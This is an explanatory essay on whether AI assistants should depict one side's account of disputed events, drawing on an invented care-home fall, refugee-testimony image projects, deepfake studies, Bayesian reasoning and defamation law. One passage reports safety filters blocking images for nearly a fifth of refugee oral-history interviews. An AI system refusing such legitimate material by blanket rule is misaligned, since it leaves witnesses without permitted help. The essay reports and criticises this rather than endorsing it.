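# Should AI systems visualize one party's account of contested events?

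## What is being asked for, and what a picture adds to a testimony

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can turn a written description into a picture or a short video. Some of these descriptions are accounts of real events that someone else disputes, such as an assault, a police stop or a raid on a village. Such an event is contested as long as no court or other competent inquiry has settled whether it happened, how it happened or who was to blame. The assistant has only one person's account and no access to the scene. Should it produce a depiction (any image, video, animation or model that shows what the account describes), and if so, what kind? Much of the argument about assistants borrows from court rules on the drawings and animations that lawyers show to juries.

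Take an invented case. A woman who used to live in a care home gives this account of a fall:

> I was going down the back stairs after lunch. Paula Marsh was behind me. She told me to hurry up, and then I felt her push me, and I fell to the landing. I lay there a long time before anyone came.

Paula Marsh, the carer, says that the resident missed a step and that she reached out to catch her but was too late. Nobody else was on the stairs, and the stairwell had no camera. Each woman types her version into an AI assistant and asks for a picture of it.

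### What the picture has to add

The resident's forty or so words leave out most of what a camera would have recorded. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, made the general point about systems that draw scenes from text: any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, from the source of the light to objects that the words merely imply, and the system often fills in what is missing. Added detail is anything visible in the depiction that the account did not state. On the stairs it includes at least this much:

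| Detail | What the resident stated | What a realistic picture has to show | Bearing on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and build | The carer's name | Two particular women of some age, size and colouring | Points at a person; a big carer and a frail resident suggest force |
| Expression | Nothing | Anger, impatience, alarm or a blank look | Suggests intent, or its absence |
| Distance | "Behind me" | One step behind, or four | Settles whether the carer could reach her |
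| Hands | "I felt her push me" | A flat palm, a grip on the sleeve, or fingers just short of the cloth | Separates a push from a failed catch |
| Light and stairs | "The back stairs" | Bright or dim, dry or wet, a handrail in reach or not | Makes a slip look more or less likely |
| Instant | A sequence of events | One moment of it | Shows the arm before, during or after contact |

Some added detail, such as the colour of the wallpaper, is harmless because it has no bearing on anyone's guilt, but the position of the carer's hands does. If the assistant shows the moment when her arm is stretched out and her open palm is a few centimetres from the resident's cardigan, the image fits both women's accounts equally well. The carer's expression then favours one account, because a set jaw makes her look as if she is pushing the resident and wide eyes make her look as if she is trying to catch her.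 Neither woman described the carer's face, and the resident was walking ahead of her and probably couldn't see it.

A picture also adds a viewpoint. The resident felt a push, so she can report a pressure on her body and her belief about what caused it. A picture showing both women from the side turns this into something seen, from a spot on the stairs where nobody stood. Hutchinson and colleagues note that filmmakers use low angles to make a person look powerful, and a view looking up from the landing would do the same for the carer. Hutchinson and colleagues also expect a model to revert to correlations in its training data where a prompt leaves a detail open. The carer may therefore get whatever face most often accompanies the word "carer", or the word "pushed".

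A video adds the order of events. It has to show the resident's foot slipping either before or after the carer's arm moves, and that order is more or less the entire dispute. A video also adds force, which AI models can get wrong. *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of four video models by the Chinese trade site DoNews, singled out fights as the scenes in which AI video most easily looks fake, because a model that simulates physics poorly produces blows without the proper weight. In a video of the fall on the stairs, that error would misrepresent the very thing at issue. A clip with sound also needs a tone of voice for "hurry up", which could be a snarl or a tired joke.

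Hutchinson and colleagues note that a description is consistent with many possible states of the world. They propose that, all else being equal, an image of it is better if it is consistent with all of those states and no others. A photograph-like picture of the fall excludes most of the states that the resident's words allow, because it shows one particular face, distance and position of the hand. Their remedies are to keep the picture as vague as the text, for instance with blurring, stick figures or people who face away, or to produce a varied set of pictures instead of one. Both reduce added detail, but the pictures would still show the push, which the resident did state. If her account were false, even a picture with no added detail would be false.

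### What the tools can do

A picture of the stairs is now quick to make. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that an image at the lowest quality setting can take as little as six seconds, and that the company's products make 4 billion images a week. Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) describes a Google video model, released in November 2026, that makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech and lets users change them turn by turn in conversation. Part of this is free. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5, a Chinese model that makes 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and accepts up to 30 reference images, one of which could be a photograph of the real carer from the home's website. Developers are working to preserve such likenesses, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) lists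 better preservation of the subjects in reference photos among its improvements. A given service might still refuse this particular request.

Much of the output is realistic enough that a viewer could take it for a photograph or camera footage. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults recognise AI images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with about 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Generated video has also become hard to recognise. In a viewing study in *DF26* (2026), people identified only 25.2% of one generator's clips as fake and mistook 24.0% of genuine clips for fakes, so they could barely tell the two apart.

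How often people recognize AI video depends on the generator. Twenty reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) identified 68.6% of clips from open-source generators as AI-made, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source generators and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the predecessor of ByteDance's current model. They also mistook 22.8% of the real crisis footage for AI output. The clips showed crises rather than two women on a staircase, but a dim indoor scene with two figures is probably no harder to fake.

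The question also applies to an assistant with no image generator. It can write a detailed prompt for the resident to paste into another service, but it still chooses the hands and the face. It can also draw a floor plan or a row of stick figures in code. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026), a Chinese trade column, describes people making whole promotional films with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which writes the animation code, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which operates the 3D programs Blender and Unreal Engine. A model that can operate Blender could presumably use it to reconstruct a scene, including a staircase.

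### Who asks, about whom, and for what

The request "draw what happened to me" covers situations that call for different treatment. The person asking may be the resident or the carer. It may also be someone who was not on the stairs, such as a daughter, a journalist or the home's insurer, who can only give the assistant a second-hand account. A rule that lets the assistant draw for accusers but not for the accused, or the reverse, needs a reason.

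It also matters whether a viewer could tell who the carer is. A reference photograph or her name in the caption makes her identifiable. A faceless figure in a uniform can also identify her if the home had only one carer on duty that afternoon.

How the resident will use the picture also matters. She may want it for herself or for a therapist. She may want to post it, where the carer's former colleagues and future employers will see it. Or she may want to show it to a judge, in which case disclosing the use of AI may not be enough. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated a manslaughter sentence because an AI video had presented a sister's imagined words as the dead victim's own, a defect that disclosing the use of AI did not cure.

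The status of a claim can change. It is untested while nobody has looked into it, and the carer may not even have heard of it. It becomes disputed when she denies it, and adjudicated when a court or tribunal rules on it. But a picture shows details that a ruling may not settle. A finding that the carer pushed the resident would leave open how hard she pushed and what her face looked like.

None of these situations has to involve a forgery. Illustrating an account means offering a picture as what somebody says happened, while fabricating evidence means falsely offering it as a record of the event or of some other fact. *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, is a clear example of fabrication. The plaintiffs submitted exhibits that "purport to capture the speech and image" of a real, named woman, according to the court's order as quoted by EDRM, a legal technology organisation.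 In two of the videos, the judge noticed a looping picture and a lack of facial expression. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* reports that she concluded several exhibits were deepfakes, meaning AI-made video or audio that appears to show people doing or saying what they did not, and imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the plaintiffs' case.

The resident is not fabricating evidence when she shows her daughter a picture and explains that this is how she remembers the fall. Her nephew would be if he posted the same file as a still from a security camera. The assistant only helps make the picture, and has to guess from the request how it may be used later. This is one reason the disagreement is much more about realistic depictions than about stick figures.

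### Why the picture is no further evidence

Suppose the resident shows her picture to the manager of the home. How much more should the manager now believe her? If the picture came from her words alone, no more than before. The assistant worked from her account, its training data and some randomness. Nothing reached it from the stairwell, so it would have returned the same range of pictures whether the carer pushed her or she slipped. Write "event" for the push, "testimony" for the fact that the resident gave this account, and "picture" for the depiction that came back. Then:

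P(event | testimony, picture) = P(event | testimony)

The vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call this relation conditional independence, which here means that the picture adds no information about the event for someone who already has the testimony.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be applied to both the testimony and the picture. Suppose that before hearing from anyone, the manager thinks a push and a slip equally likely. Suppose also that a resident is four times as likely to give this account after a push as after a slip. The testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 4, a figure chosen only for ease of calculation. The picture's ratio is the chance of getting that picture given the testimony and a push, divided by the chance of getting it given the testimony and a slip. The two chances are equal, so the ratio is 1.

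Odds after the testimony: 1 × 4 = 4 to 1, or 80%

Odds after the testimony and the picture: 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 to 1, or 80%

A manager who treats the picture as a second, equally reliable witness multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If she gives the picture only slight weight, with a ratio of 1.5, she still gets 6 to 1, or 86%. In both cases she has counted the same testimony twice. Experiments are needed to show how often real viewers do this. The carer's picture likewise adds nothing to her denial.

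The picture can be equated with the testimony only if it has no other source. If the resident uploads a photograph of the stairs, that photograph is evidence about the stairs, with or without AI. She can also correct a draft, saying that the hand was lower or that the light was off, and get a new version. Each correction is further testimony, worth whatever her word on that point is worth, which may be very little if she got the idea from the draft.

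The one exception is that drawing a scene can expose an impossibility in the account. Stapleton, in *Reasoning with Diagrams*, describes how a diagram can make explicit a fact that a reader would otherwise have to infer, which researchers on diagrams call a free ride. If the resident adds that she had not yet left the top step, that the door at the top was shut, and that it shuts right against that step, anyone who sketches this from above will find no room for a carer behind her. The sketch contains nothing new, since the contradiction was already in her words, but managers and judges could miss it without the sketch. A manager or judge who sees the problem might cut the ratio for the testimony from 4 to 1.5, which lowers the probability of a push from 80% to 60%. It need not fall further, because the resident could be wrong about the door and still have been pushed.

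A photograph-like picture is poorly suited to this check. Given the same description, an image generator may well widen the landing to make room for the second woman, which would hide the impossibility. The check works only if the drawing keeps to the distances the witness gave, as investigators do when they build scale models to test an account.

A picture that proves nothing can still help a listener follow the resident's account, and that may be all she wants from it. People can agree that it proves nothing and still disagree about what the assistant should do. Some would have it draw what the witness describes, as a police artist does, because a picture can help someone who has struggled to be believed. Others would have it refuse to make realistic pictures of disputed allegations, because a viewer cannot tell which details came from the witness and which the machine added. A third group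 prefers diagrams, sketches and models that leave the unknown parts visibly blank. A fourth would follow the courts and allow depiction on conditions, such as fidelity to the testimony, a clear statement of whose account it is and a chance for the other side to answer.

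## The case for depicting what a witness describes

People who support having an assistant draw the resident's fall mostly cite places where those in charge keep cameras out, such as detention camps and prisons. They write about law firms, charities and artists, and hardly ever about AI assistants, so applying their arguments to an assistant goes further than they do.

Abuse often happens in places where the alleged abuser decides who may bring a camera. Howatson+Company, a Sydney advertising agency that made AI pictures from refugees' testimony, wrote in an award entry published by Love the Work (2023) that Australia had banned cameras and journalists from its offshore detention centres for over ten years. The agency argued that nobody could provoke change without making the injustice visible. The photojournalist Matthew Abbott told Inside Imaging, an Australian photography site, that most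 pictures from Manus Island, one of the detention sites, came from the government and never showed the detainees' humanity. If an assistant refuses to draw what a detainee describes, people will go on picturing the camp as the government photographed it, so a refusal favours the side that controlled the camp. The care home is a milder case, since its managers left the back stairs without a camera and chose the photographs on its website.

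Another argument concerns access. A witness who can draw or pay an artist has never needed an AI company's permission to show what happened. Yavuz and Vermeulen make this point as part of a wider human rights argument in *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights* (2026). They object that journalists and scholars have treated deepfakes almost entirely as a threat to rights, and they link useful deepfakes to free expression, education, health, and justice and security. On free expression, they cite the AI-made speeches that the Pakistani politician Imran Khan delivered while in prison, and they note that the technology helps people who lack artistic skill. They also expect it to reconstruct crime scenes for investigators. They want lawmakers to limit misuse through proportionate measures that allow these uses. *Shall androids dream of genocides* (2023) similarly predicts that generative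 AI will let more people take part in memorialising atrocities.

This argument makes a ban on all depiction of testimony hard to justify, but it gives much less support to a realistic picture of Paula Marsh pushing someone. Khan was speaking for himself, and none of Yavuz and Vermeulen's examples shows an identifiable private person committing a wrong that she denies. The resident is free to tell her story, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should add the carer's face to it.

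Defenders of depiction also care about who decides how the story looks. A photographer who visits a camp for two days picks the subject and the moment, an editor picks the frame, and the detainees have no say. Jess Crombie, who teaches ethics and communications in London, raises this concern in Havlin's (2023) article *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography*, and argues that the result may be more authentic than an outsider's photographs when the people who lived through the events make the editorial decisions. Having that control matters most to witnesses whom others have been slow to believe.

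### Exhibit A-i

Exhibit A-i, the refugee project that the Sydney agency worked on, put all of these arguments into practice. From 2012, Australia sent hundreds of asylum seekers who had arrived by boat to detention on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. In 2020 the law firm Maurice Blackburn began recruiting people for a class action challenging their detention as unlawful. Its staff spent more than 300 hours taking testimony and filed 59 statements with the court. Then, as Whiteman reported for CNN in *These images aren't real* (2023), another firm's case on similar arguments reached Australia's High Court, which ruled in 2021 that indefinite immigration detention was lawful. Maurice Blackburn had to discontinue the class action.

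The firm would normally have archived the file for seven years and then thrown it away. But Maurice Blackburn writes that almost all the witnesses urged it to find another way to share their testimony, and it eventually published 32 of the statements. Some allege rape and assault. Because the case ended early, no judge ruled on whether the events described in the statements happened.

Howatson+Company proposed adding AI pictures. Its designers entered keywords from an important passage of a statement into the image generator Midjourney to get a first draft. Then they revised the draft with the refugee while a lawyer the refugee already knew was present. They went through the colour of the tents, the island's plants and the expressions on the guards' faces. Whiteman reports that this took up to a week for each person. Jennifer Kanis, the lawyer who led the project, told Whiteman that the firm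 used AI instead of commissioning artists to give the refugees more control over the result. The firm also set up a reference group led by the refugees.

The work produced more than 130 images. Some show violence, such as a burning man lying face down on gravel. Others show everyday misery. Saman, an Iranian who spent nine months on Manus, described patching holes in his mosquito net at night and officers fumigating tents without checking whether anyone was inside. He told Whiteman that his pictures came out "very, very, very close to reality". ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports that a woman who had been held on Nauru cried for two hours over the first drafts and slept badly during the consultations. She still wanted the pictures to go with her story.

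In April 2023 the firm launched the project with a website, a show at Melbourne's Immigration Museum and a hardcover book for politicians, including the immigration minister. It also uploaded the images to Shutterstock's editorial library, where news organisations look for real photographs. Maurice Blackburn (2023) announced that some of the images would go to a photography festival in Milan that November.

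The launch material disclosed the use of AI but called the result a "photo-journalistic visual account of life in offshore detention". The images had no watermark. The makers added a disclaimer to the website that the images were not real only after Inside Imaging had asked the agency about journalism ethics and critics had attacked Amnesty International over AI protest pictures, which it then withdrew. By the time the disclaimer appeared, the images had begun to circulate. The Guardian identified them as AI-generated, ABA Journal reports, but its captions called them "photographs" and had camera icons beside them.

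### Whether the images were visual evidence

The makers' launch release, printed in LBB's *Maurice Blackburn Makes Injustice of Offshore Detention Visible with Exhibit A-i* (2023), called the pictures the "first ever visual evidence" of the refugees' experiences. The agency's award entry stated that no visual evidence existed.

That was untrue. The refugee writer Behrouz Boochani had shot a film on Manus with a hidden phone, *Chauka, Please Tell Us the Time*, which came out in 2017. UTS's *Weapons of Slow Destruction* describes an archive of more than 400 photographs, drawings, videos and other items that Elahe Zivardar assembled during six years on Nauru. Professional photographers had also reached Manus. But Whiteman found relatively few visual records of daily life in the camps, and especially few of the alleged violence, which supports a narrower version of the claim. Many of the events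 in the 32 statements probably had no visual record.

The pictures weren't evidence of those events, for the same reason that a picture of the fall on the back stairs isn't evidence of the fall. The refugees' corrections added testimony, but the lawyers could have written it into the statements.

One advantage of corrections about tents and plants is that other people can check them. When Inside Imaging asked Brian Cassey, a photojournalist who had photographed asylum seekers on Manus three times, whether the AI images resembled what he had seen, he answered, "Nothing like it." He objected most to a silhouette of a man hanging from a tree, which he said looked like misty woodland in North America or Europe. He also rejected the argument that AI images are justified where there were no cameras, saying that people who construct an image will show what they want to show, however many workshops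 they hold with witnesses.

The agency replied that the project centred on the written statements, that cameras had been barred, and that the refugees had given feedback until the images matched their recollections. This doesn't really answer Cassey, who asked whether a stranger would get a true idea of the place. Saman judged whether his pictures matched what he had lived through. An image can match a witness's memory and still give a stranger the wrong idea of the place, particularly if the witness is looking at the hanging man and not at the trees. Cassey's experience was of Manus, though, and some of the statements are about Nauru.

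Other photographers were less hostile. Mridula Amin, a photojournalist who advised the project, saw it as a supplement to journalism where real photography wasn't possible. David Dare Parker thought the pictures might be comparable to police sketches, but called the image of the guards "an emotive cliché of evil". Havlin reports that the judges of the D&AD design awards refused to consider the project as documentary photography and shortlisted it as conceptual photography.

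The most serious objection comes from Abbott, who had mixed feelings about the project. He thought that illustrations could be just as moving, and that viewers know an illustration is a re-creation. If he is right, a drawing would be enough where no camera was present. The refugees could also control the result without a photographic look, since Midjourney can imitate pencil or paint. According to the award entry, the agency chose that look because it wanted the visuals to be "as evocative as possible", and it consulted photojournalists so that the images would have the composition and quality of real photography. This reason concerns persuasion, and it is hard to see how it makes a picture truer to the testimony.

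The human rights group WITNESS, which trains people to film abuses, takes a position between the two camps. Writing for the group, anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) accept AI visuals for testimony that has no footage, provided the makers clearly present them as artistic expression, not word-for-word representation. They would not use AI to depict events for which real footage exists and can be obtained. Exhibit A-i did not meet the presentation condition when it launched, but its later disclaimer brings it closer.

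Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, raised a harder problem with ABA Journal, asking what would happen if officials used AI to depict a milder version of the camps. The guards could supply testimony too. The same problem arises with the back stairs. Paula Marsh has no footage of her failed catch, so if the lack of a camera is a reason to depict the push, it is equally a reason to depict the catch.

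### What happens when the witness takes no part

People can also generate images from testimony without asking the witness about the result. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media* with 82 recorded interviews from a refugee oral-history archive, using two methods to make a six-image sequence from each. One method condensed the testimony into a single story and took image prompts from it. The other split the testimony into six remembered episodes, researched the period and checked facts before writing the prompts.

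A second AI model scored the results from 1 to 5. In the written stories, splitting the testimony raised the scores for clear, drawable scenes by 2.2 to 3.2 points, but lowered the scores for the order of events and the speaker's identity by more than a point each. Most of the gain disappeared in the pictures, where the comparable differences were around 0.2 points. The two methods scored 3.45 and 3.78 on whether the pictures showed features of this testimony rather than stock refugee imagery, such as isolated figures and dark rooms. These figures are rough because an AI judged the results, but they suggest that the image model determines much of what appears, however carefully someone prepares the words, so the Exhibit A-i workshops seem necessary.

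Park and colleagues also found that safety filters blocked images for 16 of the 82 interviews, nearly a fifth. The interviews were people's own recollections, recorded for an archive, and a blanket rule against distressing content would exclude many such accounts.

### Hiding the witness

Some witnesses need a depiction to be able to speak at all. The makers of Exhibit A-i gave this as one of their reasons, because former detainees feared retribution. A more recent project, Hearing Their Voices, has this as its main purpose. The Tel Aviv consultancy Generative AI for Good launched it at the UN in Geneva in December 2025, at an event organised with the UN's training institute (UNITAR) and the Kigali Genocide Memorial. UNITAR's *AI for Peace* (2025), the concept note for the event, includes the aim of giving a voice to survivors of wartime sexual violence who have been silenced by fear, stigma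 or death.

According to The JC (2025), the films combine footage from conflict areas with survivors' real testimony, which an AI-generated avatar delivers in the survivor's place. A synthetic voice translates the words into English and is meant to keep the original tone. The consultancy's founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky-Somech, told The JC that stigma, shame and fear of punishment keep many people from speaking openly. ElevenLabs' *Supporting protected survivor testimony at the United Nations* describes the system as designed to preserve meaning, but ElevenLabs donated the voice technology, so this is the supplier's own assurance.

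An avatar shows someone telling the story without depicting the event. If one read out the resident's forty words, its makers would have to invent a face and a manner for the resident, but not the position of the carer's hand. The risk is more in the delivery. anlen and Vazquez Llorente oppose letting AI edit the tone of survivors' testimony on its own, and generating a synthetic voice in a second language involves setting a tone for every sentence, so someone who knows both languages would have to check it.

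Anonymity also makes it hard for viewers to know that there is a real witness behind the avatar, so somebody they trust has to know who she is. The UN Commission of Inquiry on human rights in North Korea established every witness's identity before its public hearings, even though it let some testify under pseudonyms, in hats and sunglasses. An AI assistant generally can't verify a witness's identity.

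### Drawings before inquiries

The Commission also received drawings. Kim Kwang-il spent two years and five months in a North Korean prison for crossing the border to sell pine nuts. After he reached South Korea in 2009, professional artists drew the prison from his memories for a book. According to The Diplomat (2014), he explained some of the drawings at a hearing, where he said he "actually got worse treatment than the pictures", and the Commission reprinted them in its report. North Korea denied the charges.

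Kim's case is the closest precedent for an AI assistant, since artists made the pictures from his words. Their role is easily overlooked; Amnesty International UK, for example, captions the pictures as drawn by Kim himself.

The Commission treated some exhibits from its hearings as first-hand information, but it generally reported an incident only if a second credible source independently corroborated the first. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", lower than that required for a criminal indictment, and it cited individual testimonies as examples of wider patterns. It also repeatedly invited North Korea to attend the hearings and question the witnesses, but North Korea never did. So a witness could be cross-examined about the drawings, and the findings did not depend on his word alone.

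Children's drawings from Darfur, in western Sudan, went to a criminal court. In 2007 Rosemary Monreau, a researcher for the charity Waging Peace, was collecting testimony in refugee camps in Chad when some women advised her to ask the children. She brought back about 500 drawings of burning villages, armed horsemen and military helicopters. Translators wrote each child's explanation on the back, according to IWPR's *Drawn in Darfur*. The drawings contradicted the Sudanese government's claim that most of the casualties were rebel fighters.

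The International Criminal Court accepted the drawings as contextual evidence when it indicted Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, according to Waging Peace's *About the drawings*. Prospect's *The drawings that captured Sudan's genocide* (2025) quotes Fatou Bensouda, later the court's chief prosecutor, as writing that they are "not mere illustrations". Karine Bonneau, a lawyer at the human rights federation FIDH, had told IWPR that the drawings could help confirm that militias were attacking the population, but were not evidence against a particular accused. A lawyer advising the prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal had told IWPR that his office would need corroboration from eyewitnesses or other sources. Bonneau's distinction matters in the back-stairs case because the whole dispute is about what one particular person did.

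The drawings had value as evidence for reasons that would mostly disappear if an AI model had made them. In *Children's drawings as evidence of war crimes*, Olivier Bercault, a former Human Rights Watch investigator, recalls that children in the camps drew the Kalashnikov with its curved magazine and distinguished a Tupolev from a MiG. If, to use invented figures, 30% of children who had seen a raid would draw the curved magazine, compared with 5% of children who had not, the detail would have a likelihood ratio of 6. An image generator asked for a militiaman with a rifle will add the magazine equally often whether or not the child saw a raid, so the ratio would be 1.

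Bercault gave even more weight to repetition. Children who drew separately depicted the same method of attack, and it matched what hundreds of adults had told investigators. If a hundred witnesses typed their accounts into the same generator, their pictures would also resemble one another, but partly because the same model produced them. An inquiry would be wrong to treat that resemblance as corroboration.

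### What the view has to assume

An assistant that draws whatever a witness describes must assume that the account is sincere. The lawyers behind Exhibit A-i had spent hundreds of hours with their witnesses, and the Commission weighed each witness's interests, biases and capacity to remember, whereas an assistant has only a few typed lines from a stranger. A sincere account can also be wrong, and the Commission assessed whether a witness was credible separately from whether the information was valid. The resident could honestly report a push when what she felt was a hand trying to catch her.

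The view also assumes that the witness controls the details, which works for things she perceived. A refugee who slept in a tent for nine months can say what colour it was. But the resident was walking ahead of the carer and did not see the carer's face. If an assistant shows her three faces and asks which is right, she can only choose the one that fits her belief about what happened. More rounds of revision would make the picture more convincing to her but no more accurate.

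Viewers also have to know what they are looking at, and this can fail even when the people involved are careful. The Guardian's captions are one example. Another is *90 Miles*, a set of AI images of Cuban migrants that the photographer Michael Christopher Brown published in the same month as Exhibit A-i. Brown announced on Instagram, in capital letters, that the imagery was not real. Paul Nicklen, a National Geographic photographer, was fooled anyway and commented that he should have read the caption.

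## The case against realistic pictures of disputed allegations

Opponents of realistic pictures would object even if every viewer read the caption. They argue that such pictures make genuine footage easier to dismiss, present an accused person as guilty before anyone has tested the claim, and degrade the people whose suffering they show. Most of these critics have in mind charities and the UN, which publish to large audiences.

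### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains when known fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Once people know that AI can produce convincing footage, police can respond to a genuine recording of a beating, for example, by saying that AI made it. They don't have to prove this. As long as viewers think it possible, the person who filmed the beating has to show that the recording is real, which takes time, expertise and often the original file. By the time an expert confirms it, most viewers may have lost interest.

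Sam Gregory, a former executive director of WITNESS, told Gizmodo in 2023 that his group had spent five years talking to hundreds of activists and journalists who already faced claims that their images were fake. He said such claims put all the pressure on them to "prove real". He added that governments can cast doubt on images in advance by warning the public that fake footage is coming.

It is reasonable for viewers to become more doubtful. Suppose a video shows Paula Marsh pushing the resident. Using invented figures, suppose such footage emerges after 20% of real pushes, and someone produces a convincing fake after 0.2% of false accusations. The video then has a likelihood ratio of 20 / 0.2 = 100. If faking becomes so easy that the second figure rises to 5%, the ratio falls to 20 / 5 = 4. A manager who started with even odds would now be 80% sure of the push instead of 99%, even though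 the same genuine video is being shown. The carer benefits from this doubt even if she never claims that the video is fake.

People sometimes dismiss real footage as fake. WITNESS runs a service that analyses suspected deepfakes for journalists and others, and its *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases submitted involved authentic material that somebody had wrongly called AI-generated. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Many people online also dismissed a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop as a deepfake. The proportion of all footage wrongly dismissed is surely much lower, since people send WITNESS only material that someone already doubts. Some of the doubters were also confused rather than lying.

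Experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, with more than 15,000 American adults, found that politicians could win back support after a scandal by calling the story misinformation. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. But the experiments predate the current generators, and viewers who know how good those are may be more willing to believe a denial.

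None of this shows that an openly labelled picture does harm. Someone who illustrates an account and says so has not faked anything, and so has not raised the 5% in the calculation. Opponents could argue that the picture might lose its label and circulate as a fake, as nearly happened when the Guardian captioned the refugee images as photographs, or that people who learn a group has published AI pictures might come to distrust its real ones. In *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering in the age of images*, Jumbert argues that humanitarian organisations share the public's trust in images, so misuse by one can damage the others. She adds that proving serious violations of the laws of war relies heavily on visual evidence.

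The same thing could happen on a small scale in the care home. Suppose the resident posts an AI picture of the push, and a year later a visitor films the carer shoving someone else. The carer can then cast doubt on the video by pointing out that her accusers make pictures with AI. Only truthful accusers run this risk, because there is no genuine footage of invented abuse.

### Amnesty's pictures of the Colombian protests

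The best-known test of the argument is a series of AI images that Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted on Twitter in 2023 to mark the second anniversary of protests in Colombia. The protests began on 28 April 2021, when tens of thousands of Colombians took to the streets over a proposed tax increase, corruption and police brutality. They lasted for months, and dozens of people died. The images showed a crowd of police in body armour, an officer with a red splotch over his face, and police hauling a woman away from a protest. Text over another picture, of a woman in front of flames, stated that police had raped and insulted women and LGBTI people who took part in the protests. A small note in the corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

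VICE's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) reported that the Colombian flag around the woman had its stripes in the wrong order. Faces were warped, and the officers' names were gibberish. The police uniforms were also wrong, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*.

Amnesty told Gizmodo that it used AI to show the abuses "without endangering anyone who was present". Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and the authorities were pursuing some of those who hadn't. Many of the abuses had also reportedly happened in the dark, after the security forces cut off the electricity. Amnesty said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia before deciding. It told VICE it had used vivid colours and left imperfections in the pictures so that nobody would take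 them for photographs. But the imperfections made Amnesty look careless. Any Colombian could see that the flag was wrong, and a human rights group depends on getting details right.

Gregory replied on Twitter that there would be ways to use AI imagery for advocacy, but "this is not it". Later that year, in *Fortify the Truth*, Gregory (2023) counted text-to-image and text-to-video tools as a source of "new presentation opportunities" as well as new threats. He told Gizmodo that there were many other ways to keep people anonymous. He also worried about the precedent, because a large organisation's choices can hurt small local groups that governments already try to discredit.

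Amnesty took the pictures down within days. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, told the Guardian that Amnesty didn't want the criticism to "distract from the core message in support of the victims", in a statement reprinted in Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*. She added that Amnesty took the criticism seriously and wanted to understand the ethical dilemmas better. Jumbert thinks the backlash set a precedent, at least for now. Most of the humanitarian organisations she has spoken to say they intend never to use artificial images.

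The main reply is that the abuses were already well documented. A 2021 UN report had found the security forces responsible for serious violations. For *Colombia*, Amnesty International and the investigators at SITU Research had digitally reconstructed an attack on peaceful protesters in the city of Cali in which three young people were shot dead. A few bad illustrations could hardly cast doubt on all that evidence. Gregory's objection was also a prediction, and he didn't name any genuine Colombian footage that anyone had dismissed because of Amnesty's pictures.

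But the documentation also made the AI pictures harder to justify. Amnesty had worked with photographers in Colombia, and it published the pictures alongside an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who had lost an eye in the protests and found asylum in Norway. The pictures therefore fail anlen and Vazquez Llorente's condition that no real footage be available, except perhaps those showing abuses that took place in the dark.

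The resident's case differs because nobody filmed the stairs. Refusing her a picture leaves her with nothing to show, and protects footage that may never exist. Someone could consistently condemn Amnesty's pictures and accept hers. The liar's dividend is therefore a strong argument against organisations that publish realistic AI scenes of well-filmed events, but a much weaker one against a single witness to an unfilmed event.

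### What a picture asserts about the accused

Paula Marsh has a more direct complaint. A realistic picture shows her committing an assault, and she says there was none. Defamation law, which protects people's reputations against false statements, has long treated pictures as statements. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 defines a statement to include "pictures, visual images, gestures", but the courts had got there more than a century earlier. In 1893 a Scottish jury found a murder charge against Alfred Monson "not proven". Madame Tussauds then exhibited a wax figure of him, with a gun, near the entrance to its Chamber of Horrors. The museum never wrote that he was a murderer, but the Court of Appeal held in *Monson v Tussauds* (1894) that a wax figure could be a libel. (A jury later awarded him one farthing.)

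To win a defamation case over the picture of the stairs, the carer would have to show that someone else saw it, that people who know her could recognise her, and that it harmed her reputation, which in England means serious harm. The picture wouldn't have to name her. In *Youssoupoff v MGM* (1934), a Russian princess won £25,000 over a film in which Rasputin rapes or seduces a princess with a different name, because viewers could tell who was meant. In England the maker of the picture would then have to prove that the push happened, unless another defence applied. In the United States the carer would usually have to prove that it didn't happen and that the maker was at least careless.

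The word "alleged" mostly doesn't protect publishers from defamation claims, though many people assume it does. Under the repetition rule in English law, a newspaper that prints "a resident alleges that Paula Marsh pushed her" can't defend itself by proving that the resident made the allegation. It must prove that Marsh pushed her or find another defence. American courts start from a similar rule, with exceptions such as fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. A realistic picture may not fit that exception, because its invented hands and expression make it hard to call accurate.

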